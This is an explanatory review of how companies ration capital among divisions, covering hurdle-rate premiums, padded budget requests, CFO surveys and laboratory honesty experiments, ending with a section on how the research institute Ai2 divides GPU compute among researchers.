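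Moving money to the best project can also discourage the managers who earned it. *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) models managers who enjoy controlling funds. These managers have less reason to earn extra money for the company if headquarters is likely to spend it in another division. Headquarters may therefore do better by promising to leave some of the money in the division that earned it, even though it will later see a better use for it.

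*Innovation, endogenous overinvestment, and incentive pay* (Inderst and Klein, 2007) analyses a further difficulty with paying managers more for finding projects. A manager who earns more when a project goes ahead has a reason to push for bad projects too, even with no preference for size. The best contract makes the manager a kind of part-owner, paying a share of the project's revenue and deducting the same share of its cost from base pay. If developing a project costs the manager 2 in effort and its expected NPV is 20, the share is 10 percent, so base pay falls by 10 for a project that costs 100.

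Competition for capital makes this harder because a manager may do the work and then not get funding. If the NPV a manager could expect to have funded fell from 20 to 10, the manager's share would have to double to 20 percent and the deduction from base pay would have to double to 20. If base pay could not fall that far, the manager would bear too little of the cost and push for projects that lose money. A tighter capital pool can therefore make requests less reliable, as Inderst and Klein find.

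### Lobbying for a larger share

The head of a company may know which division has the best projects and still give too much to another. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, explain this with a model in which managers can neglect their divisions to improve their job prospects elsewhere, for instance by attending conferences and giving speeches. The manager of a weak division gives up little output by doing this. That manager also enjoys running the division less, and so needs more persuasion to stay.

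Shareholders would prefer the chief executive to keep a division manager by offering a raise rather than extra capital. But chief executives can often spend what they save on salaries on themselves, for example on unnecessary travel. Suppose the manager would stay for either a raise of 2 or an extra 20 of capital, and moving that capital from a stronger division would reduce the company's output by 4. A chief executive who personally benefits from 5 percent of output loses 0.2 by moving the capital, but loses the full 2 by giving the raise, because that money was available for personal use. The chief executive therefore gives the manager the capital, even though this costs the company 4 instead of 2.

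The manager of the strong division accepts the loss because the job is still better than any alternative. If both divisions are weak, taking capital from one manager to satisfy the other would require compensating the first, so the chief executive pays both in cash and divides the capital efficiently. The problem is therefore worst when one division is weak and the other strong. It moves the company towards dividing capital equally, a tendency Hoang and colleagues also found in their survey.

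In divisions of middling strength, lobbying can spread because a manager who expects a colleague to lobby also expects to lose capital. Two such divisions can end up with both managers lobbying or neither. A strict limit on the company's total spending does not solve the problem. Investors in the model already fix the total, so extra money for the weak division must come from the strong one.

Headquarters may want lobbying for a particular project to be hard work. *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux 2005) describes managers who must prepare presentations and financial analyses to win approval. Laux cites Ross's 1986 study of twelve large organizations, which found that divisions could get more capital by making a good case, but only with a major effort. In Laux's basic model, lobbying adds nothing to the project, but managers benefit more from running good projects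 than bad ones, so only those who expect their project to do well will lobby for it.

The effort of lobbying for approval also gives managers a reason to investigate a project first. Suppose a project's benefit to the manager is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. If lobbying takes effort worth 2, a manager who doesn't know the benefit will lobby anyway. Knowing it in advance would save the manager only 0.2 on average, by preventing some wasted lobbying. If the effort is worth 5, the same knowledge is worth 1.25. At 8, an uninformed manager won't lobby, and the knowledge is again worth only 0.2 because few projects justify the effort.

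Managers therefore investigate most when the effort of winning approval equals the average benefit. This level of effort may differ from the one at which they fight only for projects with a positive NPV, and the best level for headquarters generally lies between the two. Headquarters then has to accept that managers will abandon some good projects or win approval for some bad ones.

Making approval difficult can also reduce managers' pay. Suppose managers care only about pay and effort, half of projects are good, and investigating a project takes effort equivalent to losing 1 in pay. To stop managers from proposing projects blindly, Laux's contract pays 4 for a successful project and 2 for proposing nothing. If getting approval takes effort equivalent to losing 2 in pay, the company can stop paying managers who propose nothing, and average pay falls from 3 to 2.

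### A simulation with dissimilar departments

Competition may also lead departments to cooperate against headquarters. In *On the efficiency of hurdle rate-based coordination mechanisms*, Leitner and Behrens (2015) built a computer model of a company that uses a hurdle-rate mechanism from agency theory. The departments and their investment opportunities differ, and the departments compete for the same funds. Leitner and Behrens measured the departments' payoffs as their utility from residual income. When the company could afford only one project, these payoffs were higher if the competing projects were more dissimilar and lower if more projects competed.

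Dutta and Reichelstein's scheme, which charges the winner the loser's reported return, suggests why competition for capital can discourage project search. If the ordinary hurdle rate is 15 percent and two projects earn 22 and 18 percent, the winner pays 18 and keeps 4 points. It would keep 6 points if the rival project earned only 16 percent, but just 1 if a third project earned 21. More proposals help headquarters find a good project and collect a high charge for it, but they also reduce what a department can gain by finding one.

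The departments could do better by agreeing beforehand. If every rival reported less than 15 percent, the winner would pay 15 percent and have 7 percentage points to share with them. Over repeated rounds they could take turns winning, and headquarters would sometimes fund the worse project without knowing it. Leitner and Behrens conclude that repeated use of the mechanism can be efficient only if departments do not communicate, and that departments should be expected to start cooperating once they can communicate. They infer this from the low payoffs, which give departments a motive to collude but do not show how easily they would agree on whose turn it was.

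## What companies do and how much investment they forgo

Outsiders rarely see the requests a company refuses, so most evidence on how headquarters treats them comes from surveys of finance chiefs. Hoang and colleagues wrote to 992 diversified companies in eleven Western European countries in April 2010 and received the 115 replies mentioned earlier. The companies that answered were somewhat larger than those on the full mailing list, and 55 percent were in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, compared with 31 percent of the list. Respondents were anonymous, so nobody can check their answers against company accounts.

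Almost every chief financial officer (CFO) said that divisions support their proposals with cash flow forecasts or NPV calculations, but only about a third considered the forecasts relatively reliable. About 51 percent said that forecasts turn out higher than actual results. Managers who inflate forecasts to build empires would produce this bias, and so would sincere optimists and a headquarters that funds the projects whose forecasts happen to err most on the high side. Padded costs do not show up in a project's results, so they cannot be inferred from these answers.

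Headquarters had the final say on major investments in 97 percent of the companies, and nearly all used a size threshold, with a median of €500,000. On average, 39 percent of a company's capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters, and headquarters closely scrutinized 69 percent of the proposals that reached it. This broadly matches the arrangement Harris and Raviv derived, in which divisions spend freely up to a limit and risk an audit above it.

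Headquarters approved 78 percent of proposals on average, but a company can ration heavily and still have a high approval rate. In the earlier example with a limit of 95, a manager whose project costs 100 knows that a request would fail and has no reason to make one. Headquarters would approve every request it received while half of the worthwhile projects went unbuilt. The typical division in the survey submitted only five proposals a year, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that managers may hold back all but the most promising ones to protect their reputations.

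### How companies deal with unreliable forecasts

Hoang and colleagues asked CFOs how important nine practices were for getting truthful forecasts and stopping managers from overstating their projects. They told CFOs who used a practice for some other purpose to answer "not important". The table shows the share of CFOs who rated each practice very or highly important. Its last two columns divide the companies by the severity of their agency problems, meaning conflicts of interest between headquarters and divisional managers. The researchers measured severity by averaging each CFO's answers to the five statements about managers' motives.

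| Practice | All companies | Milder agency problems | More severe agency problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie managers' pay to the whole company's results | 73% | 62% | 84% |
| Require information that headquarters can verify | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Set the hurdle rate above the true cost of capital | 53% | 62% | 44% |
| Audit projects after the investment | 44% | 41% | 47% |
| Guarantee each division a minimum budget | 33% | 28% | 37% |
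| Give outside industry information more weight | 24% | 22% | 26% |
| Use payback periods or similar rules that favor early cash | 22% | 24% | 19% |
| Put more pay at risk when a manager claims better prospects | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Rotate managers between divisions | 13% | 12% | 16% |

The 53 percent is the most direct evidence that companies set a hurdle premium because of what divisions report. Hoang and colleagues relate it to Antle and Eppen's theory of rationing, but they asked about managers who make projects look better than they are, while the manager in that theory makes them look worse. A premium that corrects for inflated forecasts need not exclude any good project. If forecasts run 5 percentage points too high and the cost of capital is 10 percent, a hurdle of 15 percent on forecast returns admits exactly the projects that will earn 10 percent or more. Some of the CFOs in the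 53 percent may therefore not be rationing capital at all.

Audits after the investment were less popular, perhaps because it is hard to tell a biased forecast from bad luck once the results are known. They mattered to 62 percent of companies with four or more lines of business, but to 29 percent of those with two or three. The contracts that Bernardo, Cai and Luo derived, which give more performance pay to managers who report better projects, were important to only 17 percent of companies.

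### Limits and hurdles where agency problems are worse

In answer to a separate question, 26 percent of companies said that they limit a division's investment to the cash it generates. The share was 41 percent where agency problems were more severe and 18 percent where they were milder, as the models of spending limits predict. Raised hurdle rates show the opposite pattern, with 44 percent of companies using them where agency problems were more severe and 62 percent where they were milder.

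The hurdle result is statistically weaker than the result for cash-flow limits. The hurdle percentages correspond to 19 of 43 companies and 36 of 58, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one survey in thirteen. The cash-flow percentages correspond to 18 of 44 companies and 11 of 62, and chance would produce that gap in about one survey in a hundred. The researchers also compared the nine practices across twelve ways of dividing the companies. Twelve of these 108 comparisons were significant at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce.

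If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that these companies have more empire builders, whom a spending limit restrains better than a higher hurdle does. The five statements used to measure agency problems covered lobbying and a taste for size, but not padded costs. The table fits this explanation. Raised hurdles and payback rules are the only two practices that CFOs rated lower where agency problems were more severe, though the payback difference is small. Headquarters applies both tests to the manager's own forecast. The CFOs with more severe problems also gave more weight to headquarters' own strategic information; 89 percent called it important, compared with 76 percent of the others. If so, the pattern is not evidence against the theory of padded costs.

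A shortage of capital could explain part of the gap. Only 35 percent of CFOs in companies short of capital called a raised hurdle rate important, compared with 61 percent in other companies, presumably because their projects already compete for scarce money. CFOs in companies short of capital also agreed more often with four of the five statements about managers' motives, so companies with severe agency problems are probably short of capital more often. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation for the cash-flow limits, since companies short of capital were, if anything, more likely to move money between divisions.

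Raised hurdles may also have reduced the problems, so that their users had fewer to report. But then one would expect cash-flow limits to have done the same, and those are more common where the problems are worse. Finally, the CFOs reported whether they *used* cash-flow limits, but for raised hurdles they reported how *important* they found them. A company could have a very high hurdle rate and a CFO who considers it unimportant.

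Another comparison fits the screening theory less well. Under that theory, the premium should be larger when headquarters knows less about a project's cost. Companies with unrelated lines of business were more likely to say that their managers know more than headquarters does, but 50 percent of them called raised hurdles important, compared with 56 percent of companies with related lines. They favored the payback period, the time a project takes to recover its cost, which was important to 80 percent of them and 52 percent of the others. Hoang and colleagues suggest that early cash flows let headquarters find out sooner whether a forecast was wrong.

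A limit based on a division's own cash flow is cruder than the limits in the models. It restricts growing divisions that generate little cash and lets divisions with plenty of cash and few ideas keep spending. Most companies are more flexible, and 84 percent at least sometimes move cash to divisions with better opportunities. But 47 percent at least sometimes divide capital more evenly than they would on financial criteria alone. Of these, only 13 percent gave much weight to keeping divisional managers from leaving, the motive in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Another concern, cited by 37 percent, was what people would infer from the allocation about a division's future, and 30 percent gave little weight to any of the seven reasons listed.

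### The size of the premium

*The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, 2011) reports a survey sent to 4,600 American CFOs in October 2003, which drew 127 replies. The average hurdle rate was 14.8 percent. Most respondents named their companies, so the researchers could estimate those companies' cost of capital from market data. It was about half the hurdle rate, or roughly 7 to 8 percent. The difference between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital varied across companies about three times as much as the cost of capital did.

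For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) and a team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from transcripts of the conference calls that listed companies held with analysts and investors from 2002 to 2021. They recorded each explicit statement of a hurdle rate or a cost of capital. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7 percent, and the companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent. Part of this gap of about 7 points probably comes from accounting.

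The transcripts showed that many companies leave some head-office costs out of a project's forecast and make up for it by requiring a higher return. If a forecast shows a return of 15.7 percent but omits head-office costs of 4.2 a year for every 100 invested, the project really earns 11.5 percent. Gormsen and Huber could be sure in only 15 percent of cases that the forecasts included all overhead. The hurdle rate in those cases averaged 11.5 percent, which leaves a premium of about 3 points. If those cases are typical, more than half of the apparent premium comes from omitted overhead rather than rationing, and the same is probably true of the 2003 survey.

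Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, estimate that the average premium among American companies rose from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. The rise is more reliable than the level, because they measured the rise by comparing each company with itself over time, whereas the level depends on an allowance for overhead that they subtracted equally in every year.

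Averages can also hide differences within a company. Rasmusen cites Ross's 1986 study of twelve manufacturers, which found hurdle rates near the cost of capital for large energy-saving projects and higher ones for small projects. This is what one would expect if headquarters examines large projects directly and relies on a strict rule for the rest. But a higher hurdle for small projects may also be justified because they take up a lot of managers' time relative to what they earn.

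### Other reasons for a high hurdle rate

A company can have plenty of money but too few people to manage more projects. In *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) found that companies with high hurdle rates tend to have little debt and large cash holdings. They concluded that companies short of qualified managers appear to pass up profitable projects to be ready for better ones. In the European survey, 79 percent of CFOs rated the company's ability to carry out projects as very or highly important in allocating capital, and 70 percent said the same of NPV.

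Suppose a company has one team to run projects, and any project it starts today will keep the team busy for years. A new project will become available next year and another the year after, each worth either 4 or 16 with equal odds. If next year's is worth 4, the company should wait, because the one after it is worth 10 on average, or 9.1 when discounted for a year at 10 percent. If next year's is worth 16, the company should take it. Keeping the team free is therefore worth (16 + 9.1)/2, or about 12.5 next year and 11.4 today, and the company should refuse any project today with an NPV below 11.4. If both future projects were certain to be worth 10, the cutoff would be 9.1.

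In this example, the company refuses projects with positive NPV although it has the money and nobody has exaggerated. It loses nothing by refusing them, because it expects to do better by waiting. The 2011 paper found that measures of the value of waiting explained 35 percent of the variation in hurdle rates across companies, compared with 10 percent for the standard measure of market risk. Growth companies used higher hurdle rates even though their cost of capital was lower. However, fast-growing companies also tend to do things their headquarters has little experience with, so some of these measures may also reflect the information problem.

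Companies also raise their hurdle rates for risk. Jagannathan and colleagues found that companies appear to add a premium for their own specific risks, on top of the market risk already in the cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber found larger premiums in companies with more volatile shares. One finance chief told the magazine CFO (2017) that a premium is necessary because investments "have many forms of risk" and the usual calculation of the cost of capital is flawed.

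Since 2002, companies with strong market positions have kept their hurdle rates roughly level while their cost of capital fell, whereas companies in more competitive markets have lowered their hurdle rates. Gormsen and Huber argue that a company with little competition loses less profit by investing too little and is unlikely to go bankrupt over it. This helps to explain which companies can keep hurdle rates above their cost of capital, but not why they want to, which could be to screen divisional requests.

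Many premiums may be out of date. When Gormsen and Huber observed the same company again within two years, only 17 percent of hurdle rates had changed. After three or four years, about a third had changed. Companies revised their estimates of the cost of capital far more often, so they knew it had fallen. In a simulation, slow updating alone accounted for over half of the rise in the American premium. If the cost of capital stayed where it was in 2021, the premium could take up to 20 years to return to its 2002 level.

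A company that screens requests would also show part of this pattern. Suppose the project that costs between 80 and 120 brings in 121 after a year. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, it is worth 110, and the best budget of 95 implies a hurdle rate of 27.4 percent. If the cost of capital falls to 6 percent, the project is worth about 114 and the best budget rises to about 97, which implies a hurdle rate of 24.6 percent. The cost of capital has fallen by 4 points and the hurdle rate by less than 3, so the premium has grown even though headquarters updated the rate at once. The theory does not explain a delay of several years, unless headquarters fears that divisions would take any change as a sign that the rate is negotiable. The slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*, by Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, list disciplining divisions, preventing empire building and the difficulty of estimating the cost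 of capital among the possible reasons for leaving a rate unchanged.

The evidence on whether shortages of finance explain high hurdle rates is contradictory. Wood (2026), in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, argues that high, slow-moving hurdle rates are a sensible way to manage lasting limits on how much money a company can raise. Gormsen and Huber also found larger premiums in companies with tighter financial constraints, but they measured constraints with an index based on size and age. A young company can score as constrained on that index and still hold a lot of cash, like the companies with high hurdle rates in the 2016 study. Some limits are partly a choice. In 2016 the finance chief of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan attributed its 15 percent hurdle rate to limited capital, which was limited because the company wanted to pay for its investments and dividends out of its own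 cash flow.

Gormsen and Huber found 123 calls in which managers explained why their hurdle rate was above their cost of capital or why they had not lowered it. In 59 percent of cases, managers said that a high or stable rate creates value for investors, and in 33 percent they cited risk. The packaging company Ball, for example, kept a hurdle rate of 9 percent in 2015, when its cost of capital was below 6 percent. Its finance chief argued that investors only start to get paid once returns exceed the cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber note that many managers also describe stable rates as a safeguard against empire building. But these managers were talking to investors, who worry about empire building at the top of the company. A promise to shareholders that the chief executive will not overspend differs from a rule for screening divisions, even if the same hurdle rate serves both purposes.

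### Evidence that could identify screening

A useful test would be to follow a company that starts getting independent cost estimates for one type of project. If the company uses the premium to screen out padded requests, the premium on those projects should fall. In the earlier example, learning that the cost could not be below 100 cut the required return from 15.8 to 4.8 percent. A company that sets a high hurdle because it lacks managers, or because nobody has revised the rate, would have no reason to change it.

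Projects that headquarters proposes would provide another test. They take up as much management time as a division's projects and can be just as risky, but they involve no divisional request that headquarters might distrust. An equally high premium on these projects would be evidence against screening as the reason for it. If the reason is a shortage of managers, the premium should fall after the company hires more of them.

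The bargaining explanation applies only when price, terms and even scope are still negotiable, as in the deals that Rice Business' *New Research Shows How Firms Use Hurdle Rates Differently* describes. A premium meant to help in bargaining should be larger when a company is buying land or another business than when it is buying machines at list price. Screening for padded costs would also call for a lower premium at list prices, so this comparison alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

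The theory of padded costs also predicts slack in the projects that headquarters does fund. To look for it, researchers would need to compare approved budgets with an independent engineer's estimate of what each project required, and neither the surveys nor the conference calls include such estimates. Most companies in Gormsen and Huber's data use a single hurdle rate, which makes comparisons within a company harder. Using a single rate is also some evidence against finely tuned screening, since the best rate in the models differs for each kind of project.

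### What the investment shortfall measures

Gormsen and Huber found that when a company's premium rises by 1 point, its net investment over the next year is lower by about 0.8 percent of its capital stock. If that relationship holds generally, the 2-point rise in the American premium would reduce annual investment by about 1.6 percent of the capital stock. The relationship is a correlation, but it holds when they control for analysts' cash flow forecasts and other factors.

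To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they used Tobin's q, the ratio of companies' market value to what it would cost to replace their capital. A high q means investors value capital at more than it costs, so companies should add to it. American companies' q rose after 2002, but investment stayed low. By 2019 the accumulated shortfall was about 20 percent of the capital stock, measured against the investment that q would have predicted if the relationship between the two from 1990 to 2002 had continued.

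A company with a hurdle premium values future cash flows less than its investors do. Gormsen and Huber adjust for this by dividing q by 1 plus the premium times the average wait for the cash, which they put at 20 years. With a q of 2 and a premium of 3 percentage points, the adjusted q is 2/(1 + 0.03 × 20), or 1.25. With a premium of 5 points it is 1, and the company has no reason to expand. This adjustment removes most of the shortfall.

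That result covers the whole premium, and only an unknown part of the premium is due to screening. The calculation also measures changes since 2002. If companies had been screening requests with the same premium since 1990, the effect would already be in the baseline and would add nothing to the shortfall. Screening could therefore account for very little of the 20 percent and still prevent a lot of investment. The baseline is uncertain too, because Gormsen and Huber had to estimate the premium for 1990 from an older survey and fill in the years up to 2003.

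The investment forgone is also much larger than the value lost. In the example with costs between 80 and 120, the limit of 95 prevents an average of 38.4 of useful spending per project proposed. The value lost is 2.8, about 7 cents for each dollar not invested, because the worthwhile projects that are refused are worth only slightly more than they cost. If headquarters raised the limit to 110, recorded investment would rise by 46.9 per project proposed, and 8.4 of that would be slack. Much of this slack would probably appear in investment statistics as new capital, since unneeded equipment looks the same in the accounts as equipment that a project requires.

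## Laboratory tests of padded budget requests

In a laboratory, unlike in a company, the researcher sets a project's true cost and can measure exactly how much a participant's request exceeds it. Most of these experiments copy Antle and Eppen's model. One participant plays the manager, who privately sees the cost, requests a budget and keeps what is left over. Another plays the superior or owner, who gets the project's revenue minus the budget.

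Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that many participants gave up money to report costs honestly or partly honestly. If managers and their superiors cared only about money, every manager would request all or nearly all of what the project brings in, and the superior would approve. The experiment became the model for much of the later work, and researchers still use its measure of padding, which is the slack a manager claims divided by the most the manager could have claimed.

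### Padding when every request is approved

*The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting* (Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill, 2026) used a version of the 2001 design with 147 American business students. Each employee's project brought in 4,000 units of play money and cost between 2,000 and 4,000. When owners had to fund every request, employees claimed 49 percent of the available slack, and owners kept an average of 520 per project.

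If all employees had padded as much as they could, the owner's best response would have been to announce a limit of 3,000. This would have funded half the projects and left the owner 1,000 on each funded project, or about 500 on average across all projects. Owners who trusted these students therefore did about as well as they would have done by setting that limit for employees who always padded as much as they could.

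Individuals can differ widely around an average of 49 percent. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. About 39 percent were fully honest and about 20 percent lied as much as they could. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying.

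People seem to pad budget requests more than they inflate reports of die rolls. One likely reason is that an honest budget request gives the project's entire profit to the other person, so a manager who thinks the profit should be shared has to lie to get any of it. Drake concludes in *The Effect of Personality Traits and Fairness on Honesty in Managerial Reporting* that only a few employees are consistently honest or consistently selfish, and that companies may be able to influence the rest by paying them in a way they consider fair.

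### When the superior can refuse

*The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) separated honesty from generosity. Some managers had to state the project's cost and could lie about it. Others offered the superior a share of the profit, so they could divide the money the same way without lying. Having to state a cost reduced slack when the manager had the final say, but had no effect when the superior could reject the request. Questionnaire answers suggested that managers who faced rejection saw the request as a negotiation rather than a moral question. Even so, Binghamton University, Schwartz's employer, reports that control by the superior benefited the firm.

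Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, found that honesty still affects budget requests when the superior can refuse them. They ran 20 rounds with 120 students, who changed partners every round. The project brought in 200 and cost anything from 0 to 200, so the average surplus was about 100. Managers also received a salary of 100, paid from the superior's starting money. Some managers knew that the salary used up all of this money, while others did not know how much the superior had left.

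When managers couldn't see the superior's finances, those who offered a share of the profit claimed 61 percent of the available slack, and those who stated a cost claimed 41 percent. When managers could see the finances, the difference shrank to 56 percent versus 49 percent and was only marginally significant. Douthit and Stevens think that managers who can see what the superior earns pay more attention to a fair split and less to telling the truth. Managers in most companies can't see this, so the larger difference is probably the better guide to how they behave.

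The table breaks down the average surplus in each treatment. The first two rows are calculations for managers who always pad as much as they can.

| Rule or treatment | Superior keeps | Manager's slack | Lost on refused projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request approved, full padding | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Announced limit of 100, full padding | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Manager states cost, superior's finances hidden | 49 | 32 | 18 |
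| Manager states cost, superior's finances known | 45 | 39 | 15 |
| Manager offers profit, superior's finances known | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Manager offers profit, superior's finances hidden | 30 | 49 | 20 |

In the best treatment, superiors who decided on each request individually earned almost as much as they would have by announcing a limit to subordinates who consistently lied, and less of the surplus was wasted.

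The superiors also refused 22 to 34 percent of requests, although each refusal earned them nothing and they would probably never knowingly meet the same manager again. The theory of commitment predicts that superiors who care only about money will give in and approve any request below 200. In a second experiment by Douthit and Stevens, superiors were more likely to refuse a request of a given size when the manager had stated a cost, apparently because they would give up money to punish a lie. Annoyance may therefore make a threat to refuse more believable than it is in the models.

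In that second experiment, superiors could also set the manager's salary. Managers who were paid more claimed less slack, but the reduction in slack was smaller than the extra pay.

Refusals can still cost the owner more than they save. In another treatment run by Abdel-Rahim and colleagues, a middle manager chose a cutoff, and any employee request above it was rejected. Employees claimed 35 percent of the available slack instead of 49 percent, but the owner's average take from their projects fell from 520 to 370. If all of these lower requests had been approved, the owner would have kept roughly 650.

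This was a poor version of Antle and Eppen's limit. Employees submitted requests without knowing the cutoff, so they could lose a good project by guessing wrong. In some sessions, the middle manager also had no money at stake in the employee's project, and so had little reason to choose the cutoff that was best for the owner. The result is evidence against vague or careless limits, but it does not show that an announced limit would have done worse than trust.

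Managers can also respond to a limit with spite. Brunner and Ostermaier studied managers who could have carried out a project within the limit but blocked it, which left both sides worse off. When managers had to state a cost and the owner had chosen the limit, they blocked the project in 11 percent of the cases where they could, by reporting a cost above the limit. The rate was 13 percent in data from an earlier experiment by Rankin and colleagues. Managers blocked projects partly to get back at owners who seemed to distrust them. They did so less often when they had to state a cost, because blocking the project then required a lie.

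How managers interpret a control can also benefit the firm. In *The Effect of Endogenous Discretionary Control Choice on Budgetary Slack*, Douthit, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) find that a superior who chooses to have no control signals trust, while one who chooses the power to reject budget requests signals an above-average willingness to use it.

### How honesty changes the best limit

Headquarters can benefit from managers' honesty only if it pays what they request, rather than the full limit as it does under Antle and Eppen's rule. Under Evans and colleagues' "modified trust contract", as Brunner and Ostermaier describe it, headquarters refuses requests above a limit and pays all others in full.

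Let h be the share of the available slack that managers leave unclaimed, either because some are fully honest or because all are partly honest. When headquarters raises the limit, the extra slack it pays on the other projects is now only 1 − h times as large as before. The condition for the best limit becomes

R − b = (1 − h)F(b)/f(b).

In the earlier example, where the project is worth 110 and costs between 80 and 120, the best limit rises from 95 to 100 if h is one half. The next table assumes that neither the limit nor the project's cost affects how honest managers are.

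| Slack left unclaimed | Best limit | Headquarters keeps at best limit | Keeps at 95 | Keeps at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Half | 100 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Three-quarters | 104 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| All | 110 | 11.25 | 8.4 | 11.25 |

A limit designed for managers who consistently lie therefore refuses too many projects. With half of the slack unclaimed, lowering the limit from 100 to 95 raises the value lost on refused projects from 1.25 to 2.8. Headquarters loses only about 0.5, because the lower limit also reduces the slack it funds. Managers in the laboratory left between 39 and 65 percent of the slack unclaimed, which would make the best limit about 99 to 102. This is well below 110, so the evidence supports loosening the limit but not removing it.

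Given a choice between only a limit of 95 and funding everything up to 110, headquarters should choose 110 if managers leave more than two-thirds of the slack unclaimed. If a limit also leads managers to block 11 percent of the projects they could carry out, the threshold falls to about 57 percent. Brunner and Ostermaier use a similar comparison to explain why a limit offends managers. An owner who expected them to be honest would do better without a limit, so setting one suggests that the owner seriously doubts their honesty.

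Headquarters could do better still if it knew how much managers dislike lying. Hafalir and Menzies show in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model With Lying Costs* that if the agent dislikes lying enough, the principal can use the contract it would choose with full information. If the agent dislikes lying less, a modified contract still does better than the classic one.

Suppose managers dislike telling any lie as much as losing 10. Headquarters can grant 90 for any reported cost up to 90, pay reported costs between 90 and 100 in full, and refuse higher requests. A manager whose project costs 80 keeps 10 by telling the truth. Claiming 100 would raise that to 20, but the dislike of lying would offset the extra 10, so the manager has no reason to lie. Headquarters keeps 8.75 on average, up from 5.6. If managers disliked lying as much as losing 30, headquarters could pay every reported cost up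 to 110 and keep the whole surplus.

An unenforced cost target may also reduce padding. In *The Behavioral Effect of Cost Targets on Managerial Cost Reporting Honesty*, Newman gave participants a low, moderate or high cost target, or none. Participants reported most honestly when the target was moderate. A company could announce such a target below its actual limit, which would encourage smaller requests without automatically rejecting projects that cost more.

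### Audits and competition

Superiors in Douthit and Stevens' experiments never learn the true cost, so they cannot punish a lie. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues cite Chow, Hirst and Shields (1995) as evidence that auditing budget reports afterwards can make them more truthful. They also cite Lill (2020), who found that employees on individual incentives considered the same chance of an audit less effective when the monitor was farther away.

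An audit that only takes back the slack will not deter a selfish manager unless it is certain to happen, because the manager keeps the slack whenever no audit takes place. It may still deter people who care about looking honest. Douthit and Stevens note that their experiments, like earlier ones, cannot separate this motive from a dislike of lying. The difference matters for audits because a manager who only wants to look honest has little reason to avoid padding when nobody will check.

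Most of these experiments also have one manager at a time asking for money. In *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts* (2011), Brüggen and Luft point out that this gives little guidance on companies whose divisions compete. They designed an experiment in which three agents, each with one project, seek capital from the same principal.

Such competition can lower requests without making anyone more honest. Suppose three managers have projects like those in Douthit and Stevens' experiment, and the superior funds only the one with the lowest request. A selfish manager who expects the others to be selfish too will claim a third of the available slack, and so will request 120 for a project that costs 80. That is less padding than in any of Douthit and Stevens' treatments. If the managers instead compete by forecasting returns, and nobody penalizes a false forecast,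 competition raises every forecast. A researcher who wants to measure honesty under competition therefore has to compare the requests with what selfish managers would request in the same contest.

### From students to division managers

Both main budget experiments used student participants and small stakes. In Douthit and Stevens' first experiment, the average slack available was worth about $20, and participants were paid for one randomly chosen round. Abeler and colleagues found that people were about as honest when the payoff was 500 times larger or when they reported up to 50 times. This makes small stakes less of a concern, but the result comes from tasks like reporting a die roll, in which nobody else can reject the report.

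A student in these experiments knows the exact cost, so any higher figure is a lie, whereas a division manager usually has a range of estimates and can pick the highest without saying anything false. Managers also share their slack with other employees. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers report less honestly when others benefit from the slack, because padding is then easier to justify. A manager who asks for extra staff to relieve an overworked team is in much the same position. Church (2019) predicts that people are less honest about budgets stated in money than in physical units.

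These differences suggest that division managers pad more than the students did, but managers also work with the same people for years and may pad less to protect their reputations. The experiments do not show which effect is larger. They also test only managers who gain from leftover money, so the honesty they measure may not carry over to empire builders, who often believe in the projects they oversell.

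## How AI organizations ration compute and how AI agents report their needs

AI organizations have to divide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, among teams that know their own needs better than management does. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, describes how one system for dividing compute failed. Ai2 is a nonprofit institute where about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. At any moment, they are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

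The institute's scheduling software used to run high-priority jobs first. Eventually every job it ran was labeled "high", and jobs with lower labels got no GPU time. Researchers who honestly labeled a job as less urgent lost GPU time to colleagues who exaggerated, and there was no penalty for a false label. Empire builders have the same incentive to exaggerate when they can raise a forecast without penalty.

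Researchers also held on to GPUs by running jobs that did nothing, which Ai2 calls "squatting", because they could not otherwise get a machine quickly enough when they needed to debug a program. An idle GPU counts as slack, but these were closer to insurance than to a perk, and the shortage itself gave people a reason to hoard. We also cannot tell from the outstanding requests how much padding there was, since honest requests can add up to three times the supply too.

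Ai2 first tried to control the labels more tightly, and then gave important projects dedicated GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever the project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited. The institute now gives each project a share of GPU time. Managers set the shares in advance based on each project's expected impact, and the software uses them to decide whose jobs go first. Ai2 points out that nobody could forecast demand precisely, because that would require knowing how experiments will turn out.

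When a team has a fixed share of compute time, running a trivial job leaves less for an important one, so the team has a reason to put the important one first. Harris and Raviv's single limit for two projects works the same way. Project leaders can still overstate how much their work matters when managers set the shares at budget time, but managers no longer have to judge one job against another every day.

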